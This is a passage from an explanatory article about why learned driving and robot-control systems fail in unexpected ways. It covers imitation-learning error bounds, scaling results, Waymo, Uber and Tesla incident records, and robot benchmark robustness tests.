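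In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed other vehicles from simulated scenes. The driving networks then left the road more often and made less progress towards their goal, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on. They had apparently learned to use the surrounding traffic as a guide, probably because most of the training scenes contained several vehicles. The effect weakened as the researchers added training data.

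Some standard tests reward these habits. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), a network can get a competitive score from the car's own motion and its navigation instructions, with no view of the road.

Engineers have several remedies for causal confusion. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) mentions one system that randomly hides the car's past motion during training and another that uses rewards in simulation to teach the network which things matter. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) proposes a way to check an existing planner for the problem without retraining it. But *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), which reviews causal confusion in robots as well as cars, finds that each form has so far needed its own fix, apart from the expensive option of asking a human expert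 for corrections.

### Compounding error

People who demonstrate good driving rarely show how to recover from mistakes. A network trained to imitate them gets thousands of hours of cars in the middle of the lane and very little of cars drifting towards the kerb. If it makes a small steering mistake, the car enters a situation with fewer training examples, where the network is more likely to make another mistake and take the car even further from the situations it was trained on.

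Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Suppose a drive has T steps, each with a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). In the situations that the expert gets into, the network picks a different action from the expert with an average probability of e per step. Ross and Bagnell had already proved that, for plain imitation:

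added cost ≤ T²e

For a minute of driving at ten decisions a second, T is 600. If e is 0.001, the network makes 0.6 mistakes a minute on average. In the worst case each one ruins all 600 steps, so the added cost can reach 0.6 × 600 = 360, out of a maximum of 600.

The alternative is to let the network drive, record the situations it gets itself into, and have the expert supply the right action for each. If the network then has an error rate of e in those situations:

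added cost ≤ uTe

u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the added cost is at most 0.6 instead of 360. If a mistake takes a second of driving to correct, u is about 10 and the limit is 6. As long as mistakes are this easy to correct, the cost grows in proportion to Te.

Both formulas give worst-case limits, not forecasts. Ross and colleagues mention a simpler prediction task in which each wrong answer feeds into the next question. Their formula for that task gives about 126 mistakes with the same e and T, a third of the limit. A car that steers back to the middle of its lane after each slip would do far better. But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that without further assumptions no method can avoid the T² growth in the worst case, even if it can consult an expert. For example,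 an expert's advice can't help after one wrong turn has taken the car off a cliff.

Ross and colleagues tested their method, DAgger, on a racing game whose track floats in space. A simple program that learned only from a human player's laps kept falling off. More laps didn't help, because they were nearly all alike and none included a recovery from a mistake. With DAgger, the program drove a lap, then the researchers added the human's corrections to the data and retrained the program on all of it. After 15 rounds, it never fell off.

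The same thing happened in *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The system trained to imitate it often got stuck against obstacles, a position that never appeared in the demonstrations.

A real car can't drift towards a kerb to collect corrections as freely as a game character can, but engineers can imitate the effect by altering the images. Holtz and colleagues, for example, randomly shifted the camera positions during training so that their planner would learn to recover from its own errors.

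Newer mathematical work suggests the problem is worse for steering and braking, where the network chooses a continuous quantity, such as an angle, instead of an option from a list. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proved that errors in this setting can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and that longer demonstrations don't prevent this. For example, a deviation of one millimetre that grew by 1 percent at every step would reach 39 centimetres after 600 steps.

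This too is a worst case, and how much errors build up depends on the method. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studied two remedies: having the network commit to a short series of actions at once, and recording demonstrations that stray from the expert's usual path. It also notes that errors build up less when a network chooses its actions from a fixed list. Waymo researchers use a fixed list of small movements in their experimental models and suspect that it helps for this reason.

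### Feedback from other road users

Other road users react to the car, so the traffic in a recorded drive was responding to whoever was driving at the time, usually a person. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Waymo's experimental models on 5.6 million miles driven by the company's safety drivers and left out every mile driven by its software. This gave the models good driving to imitate, but no examples of how people behave around a car that drives itself.

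A robotaxi's caution can make a situation that was rare in its training data common, even when other drivers behave normally. Suppose one passing car in 50 cuts into the gap a human driver leaves, but one in 10 cuts into the longer gap a cautious robotaxi leaves. For every 100 passing cars, training data from human drivers would contain two cut-ins, but the taxi would face ten. If it brakes each time to restore the gap, it makes room for the next driver to cut in. At a lane closure, the same taxi might wait so long for a space that the drivers behind lose patience and pull around it, filling the space it was waiting for.

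People also expect a vehicle to do what a human driver would. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) describes a truck driver who reversed very slowly towards a driverless shuttle to get more room. The truck driver didn't know that the shuttle had no driver and expected it to back up too. The shuttle couldn't reverse, and the two collided. Better training alone would not have prevented this, because the shuttle's builders had not given it the ability to reverse. But a recording of human traffic would probably show the vehicle behind making way.

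Experiments on feedback are difficult because they need people who behave realistically. In the simulator that Baniodeh and colleagues used, some road users repeat what they did in the recording, so they can't react. Others can respond because they run on models trained to imitate people, but those models are only as good as their examples, which may include few encounters with driverless cars.

The evidence is better on how networks handle the sudden moves that feedback can provoke. Jeon and colleagues used a simple formula to extract a network's predictions of where nearby vehicles would go from its internal numbers. In simulation, the signal for the relevant vehicle became strong only in the last ten steps, or one second, before a collision. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in that time and needs about two seconds of hard braking to stop.

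Jeon and colleagues then altered the networks' internal predictions, either to correct a wrong one or to put another vehicle in the car's way. The network's internal plan changed in 113 of 181 cases. This suggests that the networks could often have planned around the danger if they had predicted it in time. But the researchers measured the plan inside the network, not whether a car would have avoided the crash.

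Engineers can also train a driving network against difficult road users. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trained one against simulated opponents that created dangerous situations. On high-risk scenes from real recordings, the network had fewer near misses than networks without this training, and it gave way earlier to drivers who cut in aggressively.

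### Do larger models and more data reduce the surprises?

Many engineers answer all of these worries in the same way: train a larger model on more varied data. The best evidence for this comes from Waymo. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. As they increased the computing power used in training, C, errors in predicting traffic fell steadily. So did failures in closed-loop simulation, which followed a curve of this form:

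failures = a × C^b + K

The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows, but each further improvement takes more computing power than the last. If b were −0.1, for example, halving the first term would take about 1,000 times as much computing power. K is a floor that more computing power doesn't remove. A similar floor in the prediction errors may reflect how unpredictable people are or the limits of the dataset, and the researchers could not tell which. They also counted a run as a failure if the model made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so fewer failures doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes.

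More data can also produce new skills. Holtz and colleagues roughly doubled their training data several times. One type of planner, which settles on a single best answer, improved more slowly after about 8,000 scenes. Another, which learns the range of things a driver might do, kept improving at the same rate up to the largest dataset. The additional data raised the share of test routes their final system completed from 55 to 73 percent. The system also learned to make way for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, which the version with less data could not do.

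General visual training helps particularly with distribution shift. Mallak and Maalouf gave some of their networks image features from large models that other researchers had trained on general collections of pictures. These networks succeeded more than 85 percent of the time even when three conditions changed at once, while all the networks without such features fell below 50 percent. The most accurate version took 2.4 seconds to process an image, enough time for a car at 50 km/h to travel 33 metres, but another version was almost as good and took about 0.04 seconds.

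Cummings argued in 2021 that engineers who respond to every failure by collecting more examples face an enormous workload, because each new sensor or condition needs its own data. This objection is weaker if a network can get much of its robustness from pictures collected for purposes other than driving.

Larger models and more training data do less to reduce underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their experiment with 30 copies of a larger classifier that had first trained on 300 million other images. On pixelated pictures, the average score rose from 20 to 56 percent, and the copies differed less from one another. On low-contrast pictures, the average also rose, but the standard deviation across copies more than doubled, from 0.8 to 1.9 points. The copies differed only in the final stage of training, so the comparison probably overstates the larger classifier's consistency.

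The choice of data can matter as much as the amount. Mallak and Maalouf report that a network trained on 14 summer drives had an average success rate in unfamiliar conditions 11.8 points higher than one trained on 5 spring drives, but only about 5 points higher than one trained on 5 summer drives. A network trained on a single autumn drive did better than the one trained on 5 spring drives. When one condition changed, training on snowy winter roads gave 98 percent success, compared with 65 percent for summer roads. *OpenLongTail* (2026), which turns ordinary videos into artificial training scenes, also found that extra data helped most when it resembled the rare events the network would face.

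More data does not eliminate some shortcuts. The copycat network in the earlier example would still be right 99 percent of the time after a billion miles, because human drivers would still repeat their last action in most steps. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a case in which copying an input is the exact solution to the training problem, so more examples can only reinforce the copying. More laps by the expert did not help the racing program either, and it improved only after it received corrections for its own mistakes.

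In the study by Jeon and colleagues, networks that learned by imitation improved little after about 20,000 scenes. More data taught them to ignore distant vehicles, but not to identify which nearby vehicle was about to become dangerous. Networks that learned by trial and error in simulation crashed far less. In the few crashes they did have, they too registered the critical vehicle late.

These results support the engineers who expect scale to make surprises rarer, especially those caused by unfamiliar conditions, but they don't show that scale makes the remaining surprises easier to foresee. The best system that Holtz and colleagues built still ran red lights in 19 percent of its failed runs, in one case after waiting for pedestrians to cross. It also made way for emergency vehicles. Nobody had written a rule for either behavior, and the researchers discovered both by watching the system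 drive.

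## What do failures on public roads show?

Researchers can examine the inside of an experimental network to find out why it made a mistake, but after a failure on a public road, outsiders mostly depend on what the company discloses. In the United States, the most useful disclosures are often recall filings, in which a manufacturer formally notifies NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy. The form has fields for the defect, its cause and the history of the problem, but manufacturers fill it in themselves and sometimes leave the cause blank.

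### Waymo's school-bus recall

Starting in September 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars slowed or stopped for school buses, as the law requires, but then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo explained the cause in a filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its software to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses, and this feature had been in place for some time without causing the problem. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that the waiting car was in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle, and the older feature then made the car move on.

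| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the release that changed the predictions |
| Mid-September | Waymo installs it widely across the fleet |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds |
| 25 September | First of 12 traffic citations |
| October | Engineers studying a rise in such cases find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves a fix outside the normal release schedule |
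| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files it |

No collisions resulted. Waymo also pointed out that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. But the 12 citations probably understate how often it happened, because a citation normally requires a witness or a camera. Police did not cite the car in the first known case, which Waymo found through its own monitoring.

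NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report that a Waymo car had passed a school bus in Atlanta on 22 September. Waymo's first known case happened on the same day, but the company's filing gives no location for it.

The filing describes an interaction between two parts of the software, but Waymo left the box for the cause blank and did not specify whether either part was learned. Waymo's published research uses trained networks for prediction, so the new prediction method was probably learned. The priority-vehicle feature sounds like a rule that engineers wrote, but Waymo's planner is also partly learned, and engineers can build such a preference into training.

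Waymo said that after the fix, the software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. It did not mention undoing the change to the car's predictions. That would make sense if the new predictions were better in most situations and the problem came from how another part of the software used them.

### How an improvement in one part can break another

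Waymo has not published the numbers behind its update, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a car encounters 1,000 stopped buses, of which 980 are city buses and 20 are school buses with their lights flashing. The prediction software estimates whether each bus is waiting for the car to get out of its way. If the estimate is yes, an older rule makes the car drive on.

The old version of the software misjudges 100 of the city buses and none of the school buses, so it is right 90 percent of the time. Engineers retrain it. The new version gets 60 of those 100 city buses right, but it misjudges 10 of the school buses:

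new errors = old errors − errors fixed + errors introduced = 100 − 60 + 10 = 50

An engineer comparing only overall scores would prefer the new version, which is right 95 percent of the time, even though cars that used to wait for every school bus now drive past half of them. The score doesn't show this change, because a version that fixed 50 errors and introduced none would also score 95 percent. It also counts passing a school bus, which could kill a child, the same as waiting too long behind a city bus, which is a nuisance.

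*Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), by Yan, Xiong and colleagues, measured this effect in image classifiers by counting "negative flips", the test images that an old model got right and its replacement got wrong. A few percent of the images flipped this way even when the replacement was more accurate overall. Training the new model to agree with the old one, especially on images that the old one had classified correctly, reduced the number of flips but did not eliminate them. The underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated partly explains these flips.

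Updating a model can make the people who use it perform worse, even when the new model is more accurate. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) found this in experiments where people had to decide when to trust a model's advice. They learned where the old model was reliable, and kept trusting the model in those cases after an update had introduced errors there. The safety operators in China who had to relearn their cars after each update faced a similar problem. So does software that relies on a predictor's output, but it can't detect the change and adjust.

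Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described the general difficulty in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They warned that a threshold engineers set by hand for one version of a model may be wrong for the next. Suppose the priority-vehicle rule applies when the predictor gives a bus more than a 50 percent chance of waiting for the car to move. If a new predictor raises its estimate for stopped school buses from 40 to 60 percent, the rule will start applying to them even though nobody has edited the rule.

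This also makes the fault hard to find by testing one part at a time. A test of the predictor would show that it had improved, and engineers would have little reason to retest the priority-vehicle feature because they had not changed it. The fault would appear only in a test of the whole system with a school bus that stayed still long enough. The filing does not describe which tests Waymo ran on the August release.

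These measurements come from classifiers, and they don't show how often updates to driving software introduce dangerous faults. The school-bus recall is the best documented case of an update that did.

### School-bus violations after the fix

Waymo told Axios that it believed a software update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). But the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may still have been running the old version, because Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November.

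That can't explain the later incidents. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin district has documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools have documented six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

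At least one of the later cases had a different immediate cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students in Austin. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who answer queries from driverless vehicles from a distance. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States.

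The agent's wrong answer was an operational failure, but the software also contributed. The car had stopped correctly, but the software's confidence was low enough that it sent a question to a person about a bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms. It then accepted an answer that conflicted with what the car's cameras should have been able to detect. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary report does not explain why the agent answered "No" or how much the agent could see.

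Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, four before the Waymo car and one after it. That doesn't excuse what the car did, but it helps explain why Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people pass school buses before it decided on a recall.

The safety specialist Phil Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall had failed to fully address the problem. He is right that violations continued, but the fix may still have done what it was designed to do, which was to stop one particular conflict between priorities. A car can pass a school bus for several unrelated reasons, and the violation looks much the same on the bus's camera whatever the cause. After a Waymo vehicle passed another school bus in Austin on 25 March, the NTSB added the incident to the same investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving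 Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. NHTSA's inquiry is supposed to establish what caused the later cases.

### The 2018 Uber crash

A much worse interaction between recognition software and rules had occurred seven years before the school-bus recall. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety operator at the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. It was the first time a self-driving test vehicle had killed a pedestrian. The NTSB reconstructed the software's output in its 2019 final report.

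The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was doing about 44 mph. But the software could not settle on what she was:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two forecasts |
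| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The unstable classification mattered largely because Uber's software discarded an object's past positions every time its classification changed. Herzberg was moving steadily across the road, and a few seconds of her past positions would have shown where she was going, whatever label she had. Instead, the software treated her as a new object after each change, and it assumed a new object was stationary until it had tracked it for a while. Uber's engineers had also not allowed for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk, so even a correct and steady label might not have produced the right forecast.

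The car was about 50 metres from Herzberg 2.6 seconds before impact. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, would have stopped it in roughly 28 metres. But the car kept its speed, and the software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Another rule then delayed any emergency response for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making its cars brake sharply. By the end of that second, braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the designers had specified only a warning sound and a gradual slowdown for that situation. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

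The NTSB did not examine how Uber had trained its classifier, but by 2018 companies normally used learned components to classify objects. The flickering labels look like what such a component produces when an object doesn't resemble its training examples. A person pushing a bicycle across a dark road combines two familiar categories in an unfamiliar way. The rules around the classifier were ordinary engineering and would have been harmless if the labels had been steady. The unsteady labels would also have done less damage if the tracking rule had kept the object's history.

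Uber's operations also failed. The safety operator had been looking at a phone, and the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including weak supervision of operators. Uber had switched off the car maker's emergency braking while its test system was driving and had stopped putting a second person in the car. It therefore relied on a distracted operator to act during the one second when the software delayed its own response.

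The Waymo and Uber cases differ in whether engineers could have found the problem by reading the code, which matters for the worry about learned systems. Engineers could have found Uber's tracking rule by reading the code and asking what would happen if a label changed. In Waymo's case, the filing suggests that the older feature became a problem only once new predictions reached it, so reading its code in August would probably have revealed nothing new.

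### Chains, floods and hand signals

A car can also detect a hazard and still respond badly. Three of Waymo's other recalls may have involved this kind of failure, though for two of them the public record doesn't establish where the fault lay.

Waymo's recall of May 2025 concerned collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. It covered 1,212 vehicles running software released before 7 November 2024. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the regulator had asked Waymo about seven such collisions that happened between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo then reported nine more, the last in December 2024. Nobody was hurt in any of these collisions.

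Waymo attributed the collisions to how its automated driving system (ADS) either detected the barriers or reacted to them. Here too, it did not specify whether perception missed the barriers, the planner misjudged them, or different collisions had different causes. A perception failure would be easy to understand with a chain across a driveway, which is thin and reflects few laser pulses, but it is less obvious why a car would fail to detect something as large as a closed gate.

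Waymo wrote that its safety process had identified barriers like those in these collisions as an area for improvement, and that it was already working on updates when NHTSA began its investigation in May 2024. It said the November software release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of hitting them. By the time Waymo filed the recall, every affected vehicle had been running newer software for more than four months.

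The flood recall gives clearer evidence about perception. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down, and continued anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on higher-speed roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

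Since the car had detected the water, the fault lay in its response. Waymo does not disclose whether a trained planner or a written rule made the car continue, and either is plausible. Flooded roads are rare, so a planner trained on human driving would have had few examples, many of them showing people driving safely through shallow puddles. A rule against stopping in a fast lane unless an obstacle was certain would also have kept the car moving. The depth of water is also hard to judge from its surface, for people as well as machines.

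Unlike the school-bus fault, the flooding fault did not arrive with an update. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have been present for four years before the event that led to the recall. Waymo responded the same day, using weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive if there was a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. In safety-engineering terms, it narrowed the operational design domain because it could not yet repair the behaviour. The permanent remedy was still under development as of 11 May, according to NHTSA's letter of that date, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

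In November 2026 Waymo recalled its cars again, this time for a fault at intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo finished installing an update on 6 November, before it filed the recall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet, and describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

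As with the school buses, the car did the right thing at first. A human driver who stops for an officer and then loses sight of them behind a van knows that the instruction still applies. Driving software updates its model of the scene many times a second, so engineers have to make it keep track of both the officer and the order. Suppose the software tracks a hidden person for three seconds and a passing van blocks the view for four. For the last second, the planner has no record of the officer, and it may lose the order to stop too.

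It is equally possible that the software remembered the officer but misread a gesture when the officer came back into view. Neither Rivers nor Claims Journal reports which part failed or whether that part was learned. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, relates the problem to the social side of driving, where people make up temporary rules and communicate them with a look or a wave. Engineers can write a rule that a car must obey an officer, but recognising an officer and interpreting a particular wave depend on perception that no one can fully specify by hand.

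Waymo issued another recall in July 2026 because its cars had entered freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone, which again leaves unclear whether the fault lay in perception, decision-making or both.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo cars stopped at the dead signals with their hazard lights blinking, some of them in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service.

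According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote assistance to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo had set up these checks early in its operations, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

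Queues of this kind can grow suddenly. Suppose 20 people each need 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute the waits are usually short. At 50 a minute, 10 more requests go unanswered every minute, and after half an hour there are 300 in the queue:

waiting time = requests in the queue ÷ requests answered per minute = 300 ÷ 40 = 7.5 minutes

Demand has risen by less than half, but a car that would have waited seconds now blocks an intersection for over seven minutes. Blocked intersections create unusual situations for other cars, which may send more requests. These figures are invented because Waymo did not publish its staffing or the number of requests. It also did not say how many cars got stuck.

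The main fault was therefore operational. As its fleet grew, Waymo kept a cautious procedure that had suited a small one. A learned component may have caused the software's uncertainty at particular signals, but that uncertainty would have done little harm if the answers had come quickly. A human driver who hesitates at a dark signal holds up one street, and the next driver may be bolder. Every Waymo car follows the same procedure, so an event that affects the whole city can make much of the fleet pause at once.

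Waymo's remedy was to give its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This reduces the need for human confirmation, which makes sense after a backlog. In the Austin school-bus case three weeks later, the problem with remote assistance was a wrong answer rather than a delayed one.

### The investigations of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's record is harder to interpret. FSD (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, so every crash also involves a driver who should have been watching, and much less of the technical detail is public.

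The most advanced federal investigation concerns Tesla's FSD in poor visibility. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that NHTSA began it in October 2024 after four crashes. The agency has since upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage before it either closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives the analysis's opening date as 18 March 2026. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and nine incidents, one of them fatal, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

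The investigation centres on a supporting system meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see properly. NHTSA (2026) set out to assess whether it does so and alerts the driver in time to respond. Electrek reported the agency's finding that the system had failed to warn drivers when ordinary conditions such as sun glare or fog blinded the cameras. Tesla has updated the system, but CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* notes that the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes.

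A failure of this kind could involve several parts of the car. The trained driving network receives a washed-out image and can't drive well with it. The visibility monitor doesn't react, so the driver gets no warning. The choice of sensors also matters, because glare can blind cameras but not radar. In July 2026 NHTSA demanded records related to an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us", according to iFeng's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). Tesla had announced in May 2021 that it was removing the forward radar from two of its models. The regulator is also examining a 2024 change that turned the warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. If the document shows that engineers expected cameras alone to fail in these conditions, the crashes would reflect a known design risk and be little evidence of unpredictable learning.

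On 9 October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into traffic violations. It covers about 2.88 million cars with FSD and followed reports that some had run red lights or entered oncoming lanes, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). Tesla moved most of FSD's driving to a single trained network in 2024, so a car that runs a red light on a recent version probably does so because of something the network learned or failed to learn. That is an inference from the design, and an engineer would need the recordings to rule out a misread signal, a map error or a driver pressing the accelerator.

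On 9 October 2026, NHTSA also opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, which are meant to drive without a supervising driver, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000 and lists no crashes. The evidence so far is three links to video footage, and the agency has not decided whether to grant the petition.

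The most serious recent cases are also the least explained. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes involving Teslas that were stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops from its reports. The cars could have perceived obstacles that weren't there, or they could have been following a written procedure for an unresponsive driver, in which case the software may have worked as designed. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) used redacted federal records to identify three more fatal crashes in which Autopilot, Tesla's older assistance system, or FSD was reportedly on. An engaged system did not necessarily cause the crash. Without the redacted passages, people outside Tesla and NHTSA can't tell whether any of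 these five crashes began with a learned component, a written rule or an inattentive driver.

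## Do robots and drones show the same problem?

Laboratory tests have found that robots share many of the weaknesses of learned driving systems. Failures in these tests are usually minor, such as a dropped bowl, so researchers can repeat a task hundreds of times and change one condition at a time, which they can't do with a crash on a public road. Accidents outside the laboratory are harder to interpret because the public record rarely establishes whether a learned component caused them.

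### From camera images to movements

In robotics, a policy is the part of the software that chooses the robot's next action from its sensor readings. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a trained network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary words and outputs movements. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, write such a policy roughly like this:

action at time t ~ π(action | images at time t, instruction)

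Here π is the policy, and ~ means that it draws the action from a range of possibilities, some more probable than others.

Suppose someone tells a robot arm to put a bowl on a plate. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common research arm, the Franka, with two fixed cameras and a third on its wrist. The policy turns the images and the instruction into eight numbers, one for each of the arm's seven joints and one for the gripper. The arm moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the policy computes the next eight numbers.

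Engineers usually train these policies by imitation, using recordings of a person steering the robot by remote control, so small errors can build up as they do in cars. Nguyen and colleagues recorded 100 such demonstrations for each task.

A robot's surroundings are usually slower than a road but more varied. Nguyen and colleagues tested theirs in homes, libraries, food courts and factories, where there are no lanes and few agreed rules about who gives way. A robot also has to touch things to do its job, often with people standing next to it, whereas driving software can treat almost any contact as a failure.

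### Changing one condition at a time

Researchers often test robot policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting groceries in a basket. Zhou and colleagues point out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from tiny shifts in where the objects start. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept the tasks but changed one of seven conditions at a time. The table gives the success rates of two well-known models and of a version of the first without a wrist camera.

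| Condition changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| Position or angle of the fixed camera | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% |
| Background | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% |
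| Object layout | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% |

Moving the camera shifts every object to a different place in the image. A network that has learned to reach a certain way when the bowl appears at certain pixels will reach for the wrong spot. New lighting changes the colours but leaves the bowl in the same place in the image. A wrist camera helps because it moves with the arm, and Fei and colleagues did not change it when they repositioned the fixed camera. When they blacked out the fixed camera, three models still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of attempts using the wrist camera. With both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero.

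The figures for object layout average the results of two different changes, which makes them look reassuring. Several models coped well with extra objects on the table but badly when the target itself had moved. When Zhou and colleagues moved the targets further, models that had scored above 90 percent on the standard test fell to zero, except that π0.5, a successor to π0, scored 38 percent in one group of tasks. The arms often reached for where the object had been during training.

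### Policies that ignore the instruction

Rewording the instruction did less harm than most other changes, perhaps because the models made little use of the instruction rather than because they understood it well. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, its success rate hardly changed in one group of tasks. When they asked the models for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success dropped nearly to zero, and the arm tended to reach for the original object.

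Zhou and colleagues found the same behavior. A model given the instruction "fdsgfdsgsd" picked up the salad dressing, as it had in training. When they removed the bottle, the model closed the gripper on empty air.

This resembles the causal confusion of a car that brakes when it sees its own brake light. If every training scene comes with only one task, the picture alone is enough to determine the right movement:

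P(action | image, instruction) = P(action | image)

A network can then ignore the instruction without making any errors in training. A test that only rewords the instruction can't distinguish a network that understands it from one that ignores it. This could endanger someone standing beside the robot, because telling it to do something else may have no effect.

*Leap-VLA* (2026) presents a newer model that can follow terse instructions such as "place salad dressing in basket". But when the researchers changed the task, the model's typical failure was still to carry out the task it had learned.

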